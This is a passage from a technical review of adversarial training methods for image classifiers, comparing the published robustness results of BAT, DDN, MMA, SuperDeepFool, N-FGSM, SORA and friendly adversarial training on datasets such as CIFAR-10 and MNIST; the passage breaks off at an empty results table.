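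The SVHN results give another reason for caution. Xie and colleagues also tested each model with perturbations computed on the undefended network, to imitate an attacker who can't see inside the model. Such an attacker knows less and should do worse, but PGD at a stated budget of 0.01 left BAT with 35.5% accuracy when aimed directly at it and only 14.1% when transferred from the undefended network. The PGD-trained network shows the same reversal, with 69.5% accuracy under the direct attack and 49.6% under the transferred one. Either the direct attacks were failing badly, or the two sets of tests used different budgets.

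The transferred DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks provide very little evidence about robustness, because nearly every defended model kept almost all its clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues explain that the undefended networks used to generate these attacks are so easy to fool that the perturbations are tiny.

These failures also affect Xie and colleagues' measure of overall robustness. They truncate each DeepFool perturbation to a series of lengths and average the model's accuracy across those lengths. This can badly overstate robustness. If DeepFool fools the model with a perturbation of length 2, but a different one of length 0.5 would also have worked, the measure may count the image as robust at length 1 because it tests only DeepFool's perturbation shortened to that length.

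BAT ranked first or second in this average on every dataset. But the average is a poor basis for choosing a defence, because on CIFAR-10, averaged up to 0.03, the undefended network scored 58.9% and the one with PGD training 57.3%. The scores of 62.3% for BAT and 62.9% for uncut DeepFool training are also doubtful because both methods were tested with the same attack they used for training.

All this weakens the CIFAR-10 comparison most. BAT's 46.8% and fixed-budget PGD training's 46.6% are both upper estimates of robust accuracy, and a stronger attack could lower one much more than the other. The MNIST result is easier to trust where it counts against BAT, because if a weak attack fools the model on nearly every image, a stronger one would too. The BAT paper did not test against AutoAttack, which appeared the same year.

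### Different norms on an unusual scale

BAT and DeepFool training without the cutoff use ℓ2 perturbations, while the fixed-budget models they are compared with were trained on ℓ∞ perturbations. Xie and colleagues note that this puts BAT at a slight disadvantage in the ℓ∞ tests. It also puts the fixed-budget models at a disadvantage in the ℓ2 tests. A fair test of the cutoff would have included PGD training with a fixed ℓ2 budget, ideally at several values of ε, since Xie and colleagues show how sensitive fixed-budget training is to ε.

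The ℓ2 norms in the BAT paper may be unusually small because Xie and colleagues divided each length by the square root of the number of pixel values. The table shows these norms multiplied by 28 for MNIST and by about 55.4 for CIFAR-10, which would undo that division, beside norms that Rony and colleagues measured on other networks.

| Network | Attack | Norm in the BAT paper | Converted norm | Norm from Rony and colleagues |
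|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD training | DeepFool | 0.182 | 5.10 | 4.96 |
| MNIST, PGD training | Carlini–Wagner | 0.083 | 2.32 | 2.08 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | DeepFool | 0.022 | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | Carlini–Wagner | 0.013 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | DeepFool | 0.029 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | Carlini–Wagner | 0.0055 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

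The converted norms are within about 20% of the others for the PGD-trained networks, so the explanation is probably right. They are two to three times as large for the undefended CIFAR-10 network. Different architectures could explain some of this difference, but it also fits the other signs that attacks on that network were failing.

The conversion puts BAT's ℓ2 results on the usual scale. A norm of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 becomes 0.55, close to the standard test value of 0.5. Under Carlini–Wagner attacks of that size, accuracy was 62.0% for BAT, 63.5% for DeepFool training without a cutoff, and 59.3% for fixed-budget PGD training. BAT beat fixed-budget training by 2.7 points, but the test used the ℓ2 norm, which was used to train BAT but not the PGD model.

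### DDN training and the question of the norm

DDN training, which truncates minimum-norm perturbations at a preset maximum, did much better against the fixed-budget model it was compared with. Rony and colleagues tested with the smallest perturbation that any of their three attacks found for each image, which is a stronger ℓ2 test than BAT's.

| Dataset and ℓ2 norm | Undefended | Fixed-budget PGD training | DDN training |
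|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.44% | 98.53% | 99.01% |
| MNIST, 1.5 | 40.8% | 67.3% | 87.2% |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 9.2% | 38.6% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | not given | 87.3% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.1% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 24.4% | 39.9% |

Rony and colleagues downloaded the fixed-budget models from the public code of Mądry's group. The CIFAR-10 model was almost certainly trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because its clean accuracy, 87.3%, matches that of the model Mądry and colleagues trained that way. The MNIST model was probably trained under ℓ∞ as well. If so, the comparison tests all the models on ℓ2 perturbations, but only the model trained with a cutoff was trained on them.

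*Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a fixed ℓ∞ budget and tested it with AutoAttack under ℓ2 at 128/255, or about 0.5. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested RobustBench models at 0.5, using AutoAttack and their own faster variant, which replaces one of AutoAttack's four attacks.

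| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2 norm 0.5 | Faster variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, trained under ℓ∞ | 86.2% | 58.5% | not tested |
| Fixed budget, trained under ℓ2 | 88.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |
| DDN training | 89.05% | 66.4% | 62.5% |
| MMA training | 88.02% | 67.6% | 63.4% |
| Best model in the comparison (2021) | 95.7% | 82.3% | 82.1% |

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues credit both the ℓ2 fixed-budget model and the model in the DDN row to a 2020 paper on overfitting by Rice, Wong and Kolter. The second credit looks like a mistake, because that model's clean accuracy matches the DDN model's.

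The fixed-budget model trained under ℓ2 is about 9 points more robust here than the one trained under ℓ∞, which is most of the 11.5-point lead in the DDN paper. The two fixed-budget models come from different groups and differ in other ways, so the training norm may not explain the whole gap. But when both methods use ℓ2, DDN training no longer leads, and neither does MMA.

The last column is harder to interpret. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say that the two versions of the test succeed on approximately the same images, but the results for the DDN and MMA models differ by about 4 points. If both columns describe the same images, the lower number is the better estimate, because every successful attack shows a real failure of the model. The DDN and MMA models would then trail the ℓ2 fixed-budget model by 4 to 5 points instead of roughly matching it.

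The DDN-trained model had slightly higher clean accuracy than the ℓ2 fixed-budget model, and it needed only 30 epochs on adversarial examples after ordinary training. AutoAttack confirmed most of its robustness, lowering the original estimate by only about a point. But the evidence doesn't show that capped minimum-norm examples made it more robust than a suitable fixed budget would have.

### A better attack with a looser cutoff

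Cutoffs exist partly because DeepFool overshoots, so another solution is to improve the attack. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues look at two conditions that the smallest perturbation must meet. It should end exactly on the model's decision boundary and be perpendicular to the boundary at that point.

DeepFool's perturbations often overshoot the decision boundary and don't cross it at right angles. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, perturbations that were gradually shortened kept fooling the network until only about 90% of their length remained. BAT's scale factor is also about 90%, so scaling would leave many such perturbations close to the boundary instead of well inside it. The cosine between the perturbation and the direction perpendicular to the boundary should be 1, but it averaged 0.89 for LeNet, 0.14 for the ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a wide residual network.

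Their attack, SuperDeepFool, adds a correction. It runs DeepFool until the prediction changes, at a point x̃. It then computes w, the difference between the gradients of the new and old classes' scores at x̃, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that points along w:

x ← x₀ + ( (x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖² ) w

Here x₀ is the original image. Suppose the perturbation so far is (3, 4) and w points along the horizontal axis. The attack keeps (3, 0), so the length falls from 5 to 3. If the new point no longer fools the model, DeepFool starts again from there, and the two steps alternate until the prediction changes. On an undefended wide residual network, this reduced the median perturbation norm from 0.26 to 0.09, and the number of gradient computations rose only from 14 to 25.

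Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues then used the attack for training. Like Rony and colleagues, they first trained a wide residual network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs. They then trained it on adversarial examples for 60 epochs, with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 2.6, whereas DDN training had used 30 epochs and a limit of 1. The table compares the two models under AutoAttack on 1,000 images.

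| Test | DDN training, maximum of 1 | SuperDeepFool training, maximum of 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| ℓ2, 0.4 | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| ℓ2, 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.6% | 38.1% |

The new model was ahead in every test, but its lead of 0.6 points at the standard norm of 0.5 could easily be luck, because an accuracy near 68% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Its ℓ2 accuracy also falls unevenly. It loses 3.4 points between norms of 0.3 and 0.4, 11.6 between 0.4 and 0.5, and 4.2 over the next step, while the DDN model loses between 5 and 6 points at each step. Such a sharp drop is possible, but odd enough to be worth checking on the full test set.

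The cutoff of 2.6 probably had little effect. The finished model had a median margin of about 1 on the images tested, so most perturbations would have been far below the limit even at the end of training. This was close to minimum-norm training with an accurate attack and no cutoff, and clean accuracy didn't suffer. In the BAT experiments, by contrast, DeepFool training without a cutoff had the lowest clean accuracy of any method on CIFAR-10. Perhaps much of the harm that BAT's cutoff prevents comes from DeepFool's errors rather than from long perturbations themselves. This is only a guess, because the two sets of experiments differ in architecture, training schedule and much else.

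Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not test the same attack with different limits, which would have shown how much the limit matters. They also did not train a new fixed-budget model for comparison. They chose the DDN model because it had already proved more robust than a PGD-trained one. The evidence for that was the comparison across norms in the DDN paper.

### MMA and a stronger test

Ding and colleagues tested MMA, which leaves out adversarial examples once an image's margin reaches d_max, more thoroughly than Xie and colleagues tested BAT. For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, they trained 32 models with various methods and settings. They attacked each model with PGD from ten random starting points and with the perturbations that PGD had found for the other 31 models. An image counted as robust only if all 320 attempts failed.

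The table gives their results for PGD training with three budgets and MMA training with three values of d_max. It also includes TRADES, a fixed-budget method whose loss has one term for accuracy on clean images and another that penalises changes in the model's prediction caused by perturbations within the budget.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
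| PGD, ε = 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| PGD, ε = 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| MMA, d_max = 20/255 | 86.6% | 66.9% | 46.9% | 16.6% | 3.3% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

Against attacks of size 8/255, the best MMA model was only 0.7 points more accurate than a model trained with PGD at that budget, and their clean accuracy was similar. Against attacks of size 16/255, its lead over the same model grew to 6.6 points. PGD training with a budget of 16/255 did even better against these larger attacks, but its clean accuracy was more than 15 points lower. MMA seems to offer a reasonable balance over a range of perturbation sizes, which is useful when the strength of an attack is unknown.

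Training with a cutoff was also much less sensitive to its setting. Raising the cutoff, d_max, from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points, while raising the fixed PGD budget from 8/255 to 24/255 produced a model that did little better than chance on ten classes. Ding and colleagues avoided this collapse by increasing the budget from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs, which gave 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255.

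The MMA paper also compares margins after training on 500 CIFAR-10 training images, using an ℓ2 version of each method. After PGD training with ε = 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with d_max = 3. Training with the fixed budget enlarged margins that were already large and left many small ones almost unchanged. This is good evidence that MMA focuses training on vulnerable images as intended, although a budget of 2.5 is five times the usual test norm and therefore a hard setting for PGD training.

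TRADES weakens the case for MMA even in the original tests. Compared with MMA at d_max = 32/255, it had slightly higher clean accuracy and 5.7 points higher robust accuracy at 8/255. MMA was ahead only at budgets of 16/255 and above. Accuracy averaged over clean images and all eight budgets was 30.5% for TRADES and 29.4% for MMA. Ding and colleagues say the two ideas could be combined.

The more serious criticism came from tests with AutoAttack. Fakorede and colleagues compared MMA with fixed-budget PGD training on CIFAR-10, using the same wide residual architecture for both and attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

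| Test | Fixed-budget PGD training | MMA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.21% | 86.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.12% | 57.12% |
| SPSA (uses no gradients from the model) | 61.05% | 59.87% |
| AutoAttack | 51.92% | 44.52% |

Under PGD, MMA was a point ahead. Under AutoAttack, it was 7.4 points behind. For scale, RobustBench's top model at this budget has 75.28%.

Fakorede and colleagues were promoting their own method, and they chose the learning rate and batch size for the competing methods, which may not have suited MMA. But poor tuning would not explain why one MMA model's accuracy is 12.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the fixed-budget model's is only 4.2 points lower. PGD evidently missed many perturbations that fool the MMA model.

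Ding and colleagues had checked for this kind of problem by running SPSA on their MMA models. SPSA found no adversarial examples for the first 100 test images on which PGD had failed. The check was too weak, because in the later tests SPSA overstated MMA's robustness even more than PGD did.

One possible cause is the flat loss around each image. Ding and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a clean loss, but if some flatness remained, it would have weakened the PGD attacks they used to test the finished models.

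## Can truncating perturbations make training less stable?

Truncating perturbations can weaken training that relies on a one-step attack. The evidence comes from fast adversarial training, which adds random noise to an image, takes one gradient step and clips the result to the budget ε. Removing the clipping raised robust accuracy. Removing it and using more noise also kept models robust at budgets where the clipped method failed completely, though the extra noise probably accounts for most of that stability.

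### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM needs one gradient computation per attack, while ten-step PGD needs ten. But FGSM training can fail suddenly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs, accuracy against multi-step attacks drops to nearly zero, while accuracy against FGSM stays high and sometimes exceeds clean accuracy.

In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at several ℓ∞ budgets. They tested each model at its training budget with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. Robust accuracy was 56.3% at 6/255 and zero at 8/255. Clean accuracy was slightly higher at the larger budget (86.4% against 85.6%), so the loss of robustness could not be detected from clean accuracy alone.

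In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed model with FGSM steps of different sizes. The model classified 38.2% of images correctly at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255, but PGD reduced its accuracy below 0.2% at all three sizes. The researchers explain that the loss rises near the image and falls again further along the FGSM direction, so a single long step jumps over the region where the model is wrong, while PGD's smaller steps can land in it. Training always uses the same step length, so the model can learn to resist perturbations of roughly that length and remain vulnerable to shorter ones.

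### Adding noise, with and without clipping

Random-start FGSM (RS-FGSM), which Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed in 2020, makes the attack less predictable. It first adds noise η, drawn evenly between −ε and ε for each pixel value, then takes an FGSM step of size α from the noisy image:

δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) )

The usual α is 1.25ε. The clipping is the same as PGD's projection under ℓ∞. It shrinks only the entries whose magnitude exceeds ε, so it can change the perturbation's direction, unlike truncation under ℓ2.

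De Jorge and colleagues propose N-FGSM, which draws noise between −2ε and 2ε, takes a step of size ε and does not clip the perturbation.

For example, a pixel has a value of 100 out of 255, the budget is 8 and the gradient is positive, so both methods step upward. If RS-FGSM draws noise of +6, its step of 10 brings the change to +16, which clipping cuts to +8, and the pixel ends at 108. With the same noise, N-FGSM's step of 8 gives +14 without clipping, and the pixel ends at 114. N-FGSM's largest possible noise, +16, would give +24, three times the nominal budget. Noise of −16 would give −8, which moves the pixel against the gradient. If the gradient's sign doesn't depend on the noise, N-FGSM changes about half of all pixel values by more than 8.

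Teymourian and colleagues point out that N-FGSM still keeps pixel values in their valid range. A pixel at 250 that receives +24 would reach 274, so the method sets it to 255. The largest change this allows depends on the pixel's starting value, not on ε.

De Jorge and colleagues also calculate the average squared ℓ2 norm of each attack's perturbations, ignoring the limits on valid pixel values. For an image with d pixel values, it is (7/3)dε² for N-FGSM, dε² for FGSM and (101/128)dε² for RS-FGSM. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the square roots are about 2.66, 1.74 and 1.54. N-FGSM perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as FGSM perturbations, and RS-FGSM perturbations are slightly shorter than FGSM perturbations.

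### What happens when only the clipping changes

To isolate the effect of clipping, de Jorge and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with noise of up to ε, 2ε, 3ε or 4ε, where ε was 8/255. For each amount of noise, they clipped the perturbations at ε, 2ε or 3ε, or not at all. At each noise level, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose with looser clipping, and clipping lowered it more when there was more noise. They plotted averages over three runs.

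Other tables in the paper give exact figures for a similar comparison. All four models below were trained with noise of up to 8/255, and only RS-FGSM used clipping. The third column gives the average distance each pixel value moves in the gradient's direction, calculated from the noise and step sizes.

| Step size (out of 255) | Clipping | Average movement | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
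|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | 6 | 85.0% | 44.4% |
| 10 (RS-FGSM) | At 8 | 6.9 | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| 8 | None | 8 | 81.6% | 48.2% |
| 10 | None | 10 | 77.3% | 49.7% |

With a step of 10, removing the clipping raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 6.7. The clipped model's results fall between those of the unclipped models with steps of 6 and 8. At this budget, clipping seems to have much the same effect as a smaller step, weakening the attack without making training collapse.

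De Jorge and colleagues give a similar explanation, having found that the loss on perturbed images tended to be lower after clipping than before. In *Batch-in-Batch*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the initial noise, which has already used up much of the change that clipping allows and so leaves less for the gradient step.

The same calculation explains why clipping matters more when there is more noise. Without clipping, a step of 8 gives an average movement of 8, however large the noise. Clipping at 8 reduces this average to 6 for noise of up to 8, 4 for noise of up to 16, and 2 for noise of up to 32, so a clipped attack with a lot of noise is mostly noise.

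### Is clipping what causes the collapse?

RS-FGSM collapses at larger perturbation budgets, while N-FGSM usually doesn't. The table shows de Jorge and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, with clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy at the training budget.

| Training method | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.6 / 56.3 | 86.4 / 0.0 | 82.1 / 0.0 | 77.1 / 0.0 |
| RS-FGSM | 87.0 / 54.9 | 84.1 / 46.1 | 85.2 / 0.0 | 76.7 / 0.0 |
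| N-FGSM | 84.7 / 56.6 | 80.6 / 48.1 | 76.0 / 41.6 | 63.2 / 27.7 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 84.8 / 58.9 | 80.7 / 51.3 | 76.1 / 45.0 | 62.1 / 32.2 |

The pattern was similar on other datasets. RS-FGSM collapsed on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, where N-FGSM kept 26.5% robust accuracy, and on SVHN at 6/255, where N-FGSM kept 58.4%. On ImageNet at 6/255, neither method collapsed, and N-FGSM led by only 0.6 points. N-FGSM was also robust to AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, though its robust accuracy was lower than under PGD, at 44.4% for 8/255 and 19.0% for 16/255.

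N-FGSM differs from RS-FGSM in its noise, step size and clipping, so this comparison can't show which change prevents the collapse. Other results suggest that the noise is essential. Without clipping, a step of 10/255 gave 49.7% robust accuracy with noise of up to 8/255, but 0% with noise of up to 4/255. Increasing the step to 12/255 with noise of up to 8/255 also caused a collapse. Removing the clipping is not enough to keep training stable. Clipping may contribute to collapse indirectly, because it makes the large noise that prevents collapse much less useful.

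PGD training is further evidence that clipping is not harmful in itself. Ten-step PGD clips after every step, yet training with it didn't collapse at any of these budgets. Unlike RS-FGSM, PGD keeps searching after clipping, so later steps can compensate when clipping weakens an earlier one.

Shortening perturbations by varying amounts can prevent collapse. De Jorge and colleagues multiplied each entry of RS-FGSM's clipped perturbation by a random number between 0 and 1. On a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, this raised robust accuracy from zero to 39.4%. N-FGSM reached a higher 49.5%, probably because its attacks were stronger, but the random shortening still avoided collapse at every budget tested.

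This result fits the explanation Teymourian and colleagues prefer, that training needs perturbations that vary in size and direction. RS-FGSM's clipping removes some of that variety. With a budget of 8 and a step of 10, the change to each pixel value before clipping lies anywhere between 2 and 18 in the gradient's direction, so clipping reduces the change to exactly 8 for five eighths of the pixel values.

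Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) argued that RS-FGSM's noise helps mainly because the perturbations have a smaller ℓ2 norm after clipping. This earlier explanation fits N-FGSM less well, because N-FGSM's perturbations are larger than FGSM's, yet training on them is more stable.

### The cost in clean accuracy

De Jorge and colleagues say they saw no significant drop in clean accuracy without clipping, but this depends on which method N-FGSM is compared with. At 8/255, its clean accuracy of 80.6% is close to the 80.7% of ten-step PGD and the 81.9% of GradAlign, which penalises sharp changes in the gradient and takes three times as long to train. Compared with RS-FGSM, N-FGSM's clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower and its robust accuracy is 2 points higher.

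Most of the drop in clean accuracy seems to come from the gradient step. With a step of 8/255 and no clipping, increasing the noise from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by only 1 point. Increasing the step from 8/255 to 10/255 at the higher noise level lowered clean accuracy by another 4.1 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points.

### Choosing the step size during training

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, also leaves out clipping to the ε-ball, but it shortens the gradient step when the loss surface becomes curved. After each batch, it compares the gradient at the perturbed images with the gradient that produced the perturbations. If the loss is nearly linear, the two agree and a moving average v stays close to 1. Curvature that bends the loss back down lowers v. The largest step for the next batch is

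α* = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) )

with pixel values between 0 and 1, or simply 2ε if v is 1 or more. At 8/255, a v of 0.5 gives a maximum of about 10/255, and any v above about 0.68 gives the full 16/255. SORA then draws a separate step size for each pixel value between zero and α*. Since it starts from noise of up to ε, one value can change by as much as 3ε, the same as in N-FGSM.

The paper compares four fast methods on CIFAR-10. ATAS adapts the step size to each image's past gradients, and MultiGrad changes only the pixel values whose gradients have the same sign across several random starts. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under ten-step PGD.

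| Method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 79.05 / 48.73 | 69.36 / 37.54 | 61.20 / 29.23 |
| SORA | 79.90 / 48.64 | 72.18 / 37.32 | 67.66 / 27.12 |
| ATAS | 87.25 / 41.91 | 86.89 / 12.08 | 83.89 / 8.86 |
| MultiGrad | 80.62 / 43.33 | 73.50 / 36.65 | 74.87 / 0.00 |

N-FGSM was the most robust at 16/255, but SORA was only 2.1 points behind, and its clean accuracy was 6.5 points higher. The methods differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of clipping from the table.

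On PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, N-FGSM had 1.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 35.5% for SORA. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 18.8% to 37.1% on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10. Unclipped training can therefore fail too, and a shorter step can help. SORA used its maximum step almost throughout training on CIFAR-10 but kept adjusting its step on PathMNIST.

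A fixed limit on the step worked less well. In an ablation on PathMNIST, clamping SORA's step size reduced accuracy under PGD from 45.6% to 34.1% and raised clean accuracy from 84.7% to 86.8%. Clipping the whole perturbation on CIFAR-10 also lowered accuracy under attack and raised clean accuracy.

Other recent work also adjusts the step instead of clipping the perturbation afterwards. Teymourian and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Zhao and co-authors that sets each image's step size according to how similar the initial noise is to the gradient direction. Wu and colleagues keep N-FGSM's unclipped step but make several copies of each image, spread their starting noise more evenly and choose which copies to train on. They report that this improves robust accuracy by over 13% compared with N-FGSM on SVHN at 8/255.

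### From one-step attacks to minimum-norm attacks

DeepFool and DDN have less of the weakness that leads to catastrophic overfitting with FGSM. FGSM takes one step of a fixed length without checking whether the result fools the model, so the model can learn to resist only perturbations of that length. This would be harder with DeepFool and DDN, because they are minimum-norm attacks, which check whether the model is fooled and produce perturbations of varying length.

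A cutoff makes perturbations less varied by giving all the ones it truncates the same length. RS-FGSM's clipping similarly sets many pixel values to exactly ε. But BAT's cutoff changes with every batch, and DDN training truncates only after a long search, so training with either seems unlikely to collapse in a similar way.

The weakening effect of clipping is more likely to carry over. Compared with uncut DeepFool training, BAT gained clean accuracy but lost robustness to large perturbations, as RS-FGSM does compared with unclipped training. This is compatible with the claim that BAT converges faster, which is about speed.

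N-FGSM's success doesn't show that oversized DeepFool perturbations are safe to keep. N-FGSM perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's, while a DeepFool perturbation that overshoots can be several times longer than necessary. Random noise also accounts for more than half of an N-FGSM perturbation's squared norm, and noise moves an image very little towards any particular class. When DeepFool overshoots, the whole perturbation follows the model's gradients, so it is more likely to change what the image shows.

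## Would a separate limit for each example work better?

Separate limits usually raise clean accuracy compared with a fixed budget, but have little effect on robust accuracy. In AutoAttack tests of one type of network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +2.1 points. The largest gains came from giving longer perturbations to images the model already classifies confidently, whereas a global cutoff shortens the perturbations of such images. Nearly all these methods set the limits from a model's own predictions, so they can't detect whether a perturbation has crossed the true boundary.

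### A radius that rises and falls

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) gives each training image its own ℓ∞ radius. In one of its CIFAR-10 examples, a photograph of a bird has images of deer within 8/255 of it. In another, a photograph of a deer still shows a deer under much larger perturbations. A fixed radius of 8/255 would be too large for the bird and needlessly small for the deer.

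They also claim that the ε-balls around images of different classes overlap, but for images in the dataset, the distances measured by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues contradict this. The bird example doesn't depend on overlap, though, since an altered image can change class without coming near any other image in the dataset.

Ideally, each radius would be as large as possible without reaching another class. Nobody knows that distance, so Balaji and colleagues adjust each radius according to whether PGD succeeds. Each epoch updates an image's radius r as follows.

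1. Attack the image with a radius of r + γ. If the model still gives the correct label, the candidate radius is r + γ.
2. Otherwise, attack with r. If the model now gives the correct label, the candidate is r.
3. If both attacks succeed, the candidate is r − γ.
4. Set the new radius to 0.9 times r plus 0.1 times the candidate.

For CIFAR-10, γ is 1.9 (out of 255). The table shows one image whose radius starts at 8 and whose margin shrinks in the third epoch.

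| Epoch | Old radius | Larger attack | Attack at old radius | Candidate | New radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | Fails at 9.90 | Not needed | 9.90 | 8.19 |
| 2 | 8.19 | Succeeds at 10.09 | Fails | 8.19 | 8.19 |
| 3 | 8.19 | Succeeds at 10.09 | Succeeds | 6.29 | 8.00 |

The averaging in step 4 limits the change to 0.19 per epoch, so a radius would take more than 40 epochs to fall from 8 to zero. If the image's model margin stayed the same, the radius would settle no more than 1.9 below that margin, at a size where the attack fails. The model would then train mostly on altered images that it already classifies correctly, as it often does under BAT.

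A new network predicts almost at random, so nearly every attack would succeed and the radii would shrink quickly. To prevent this, Balaji and colleagues begin with five or ten epochs at a fixed radius of 8. When the model misclassifies an image without any attack, they train on the clean image.

They compared the method with fixed-budget training at 8/255, testing both with 1,000-step PGD at the same budget. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

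| Dataset and network | Fixed budget | Separate radii |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.2 / 42.4 | 87.3 / 41.2 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 86.9 / 44.8 | 91.3 / 46.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.1 / 19.9 | 63.9 / 17.1 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 59.6 / 25.5 | 68.8 / 24.4 |

Clean accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points, while the change in robust accuracy ranged from −2.8 to +1.7 points. (For the wide network on CIFAR-10, two other tables in the paper give a clean accuracy of 90.7%.) A smaller fixed budget also raises clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained models at every fixed budget from 1/255 to 8/255. None matched the combination of clean and robust accuracy that separate radii gave. The average radius ended up at about 11, so the method didn't gain clean accuracy by making perturbations smaller overall.

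The ImageNet results look more like a trade of robustness to larger perturbations for robustness to smaller ones. Replacing a fixed budget of 16/255 with separate radii raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 51.0% to 62.7%. Its robust accuracy rose from 49.1% to 54.6% at 8/255 but fell from 35.8% to 22.7% at 16/255. A smaller fixed budget might have done the same, but the ImageNet comparison doesn't include one.

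These experiments predate AutoAttack, and one result suggests that PGD may have overestimated the method's robustness. On CIFAR-10, the wide network trained with separate radii had higher accuracy than the fixed-budget network under direct attack, but 4.6 points lower accuracy under attacks transferred from a second copy of each model.

### Stopping the attack early

Friendly adversarial training limits each perturbation without storing a radius. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) run PGD within the usual budget but stop soon after the model first gets the altered image wrong. They look for an altered image with a low loss among those that fool the model, whereas PGD training looks for the one with the highest loss.

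Suppose PGD takes steps of 2/255 and the budget is 8/255. If the attack on one image crosses the model's decision boundary at 3/255, friendly training can stop at 4/255, while ordinary PGD continues to 8/255. If the boundary for a second image is at 11/255, both methods use the whole budget without reaching it. Raising the budget to 16/255 doesn't change friendly training's perturbation of the first image, but lets its attack on the second continue to 12/255. With friendly training, a larger budget therefore lengthens only the perturbations of images that are hard to fool, which is a good reason to expect it to tolerate larger budgets than PGD training does.

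Zhang and colleagues argue that full-strength PGD causes a "cross-over mixture" problem, in which altered images of one class end up among natural images of another. The model then has to give different labels to inputs that it represents similarly. On CIFAR-10, this mixing can happen in the network's internal representation, where a small change in the pixels can have a large effect. It can't happen in pixel space at the usual perturbation budget, because images of different classes are too far apart.

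Early stopping also saves computation, because easy images need few PGD steps. As the model becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps to fool it, so the training examples automatically get stronger.

A friendly version of TRADES reached 86.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, and 55.4% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) cites these figures from Zhang and colleagues' paper. In Huang and colleagues' own run, ordinary TRADES had 84.9% clean and 55.1% robust accuracy.

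Results under AutoAttack are similar. In *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, Yang and Xu (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with both methods. Friendly training raised clean accuracy from 84.7% to 88.3% and lowered robust accuracy only from 43.7% to 43.3%. On SVHN, it raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 points.

An experiment in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) suggests that the gain doesn't depend on removing harmful perturbations. For each image, the method saves the point where PGD first fools the model, lets PGD finish its remaining steps, and trains on both that point and the final one with the original label. The table shows the effect of adding the early point to a version of PGD training that also discourages overconfident predictions. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy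 at 8/255, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Full-strength example only | With the early example added |
|---|---|---|
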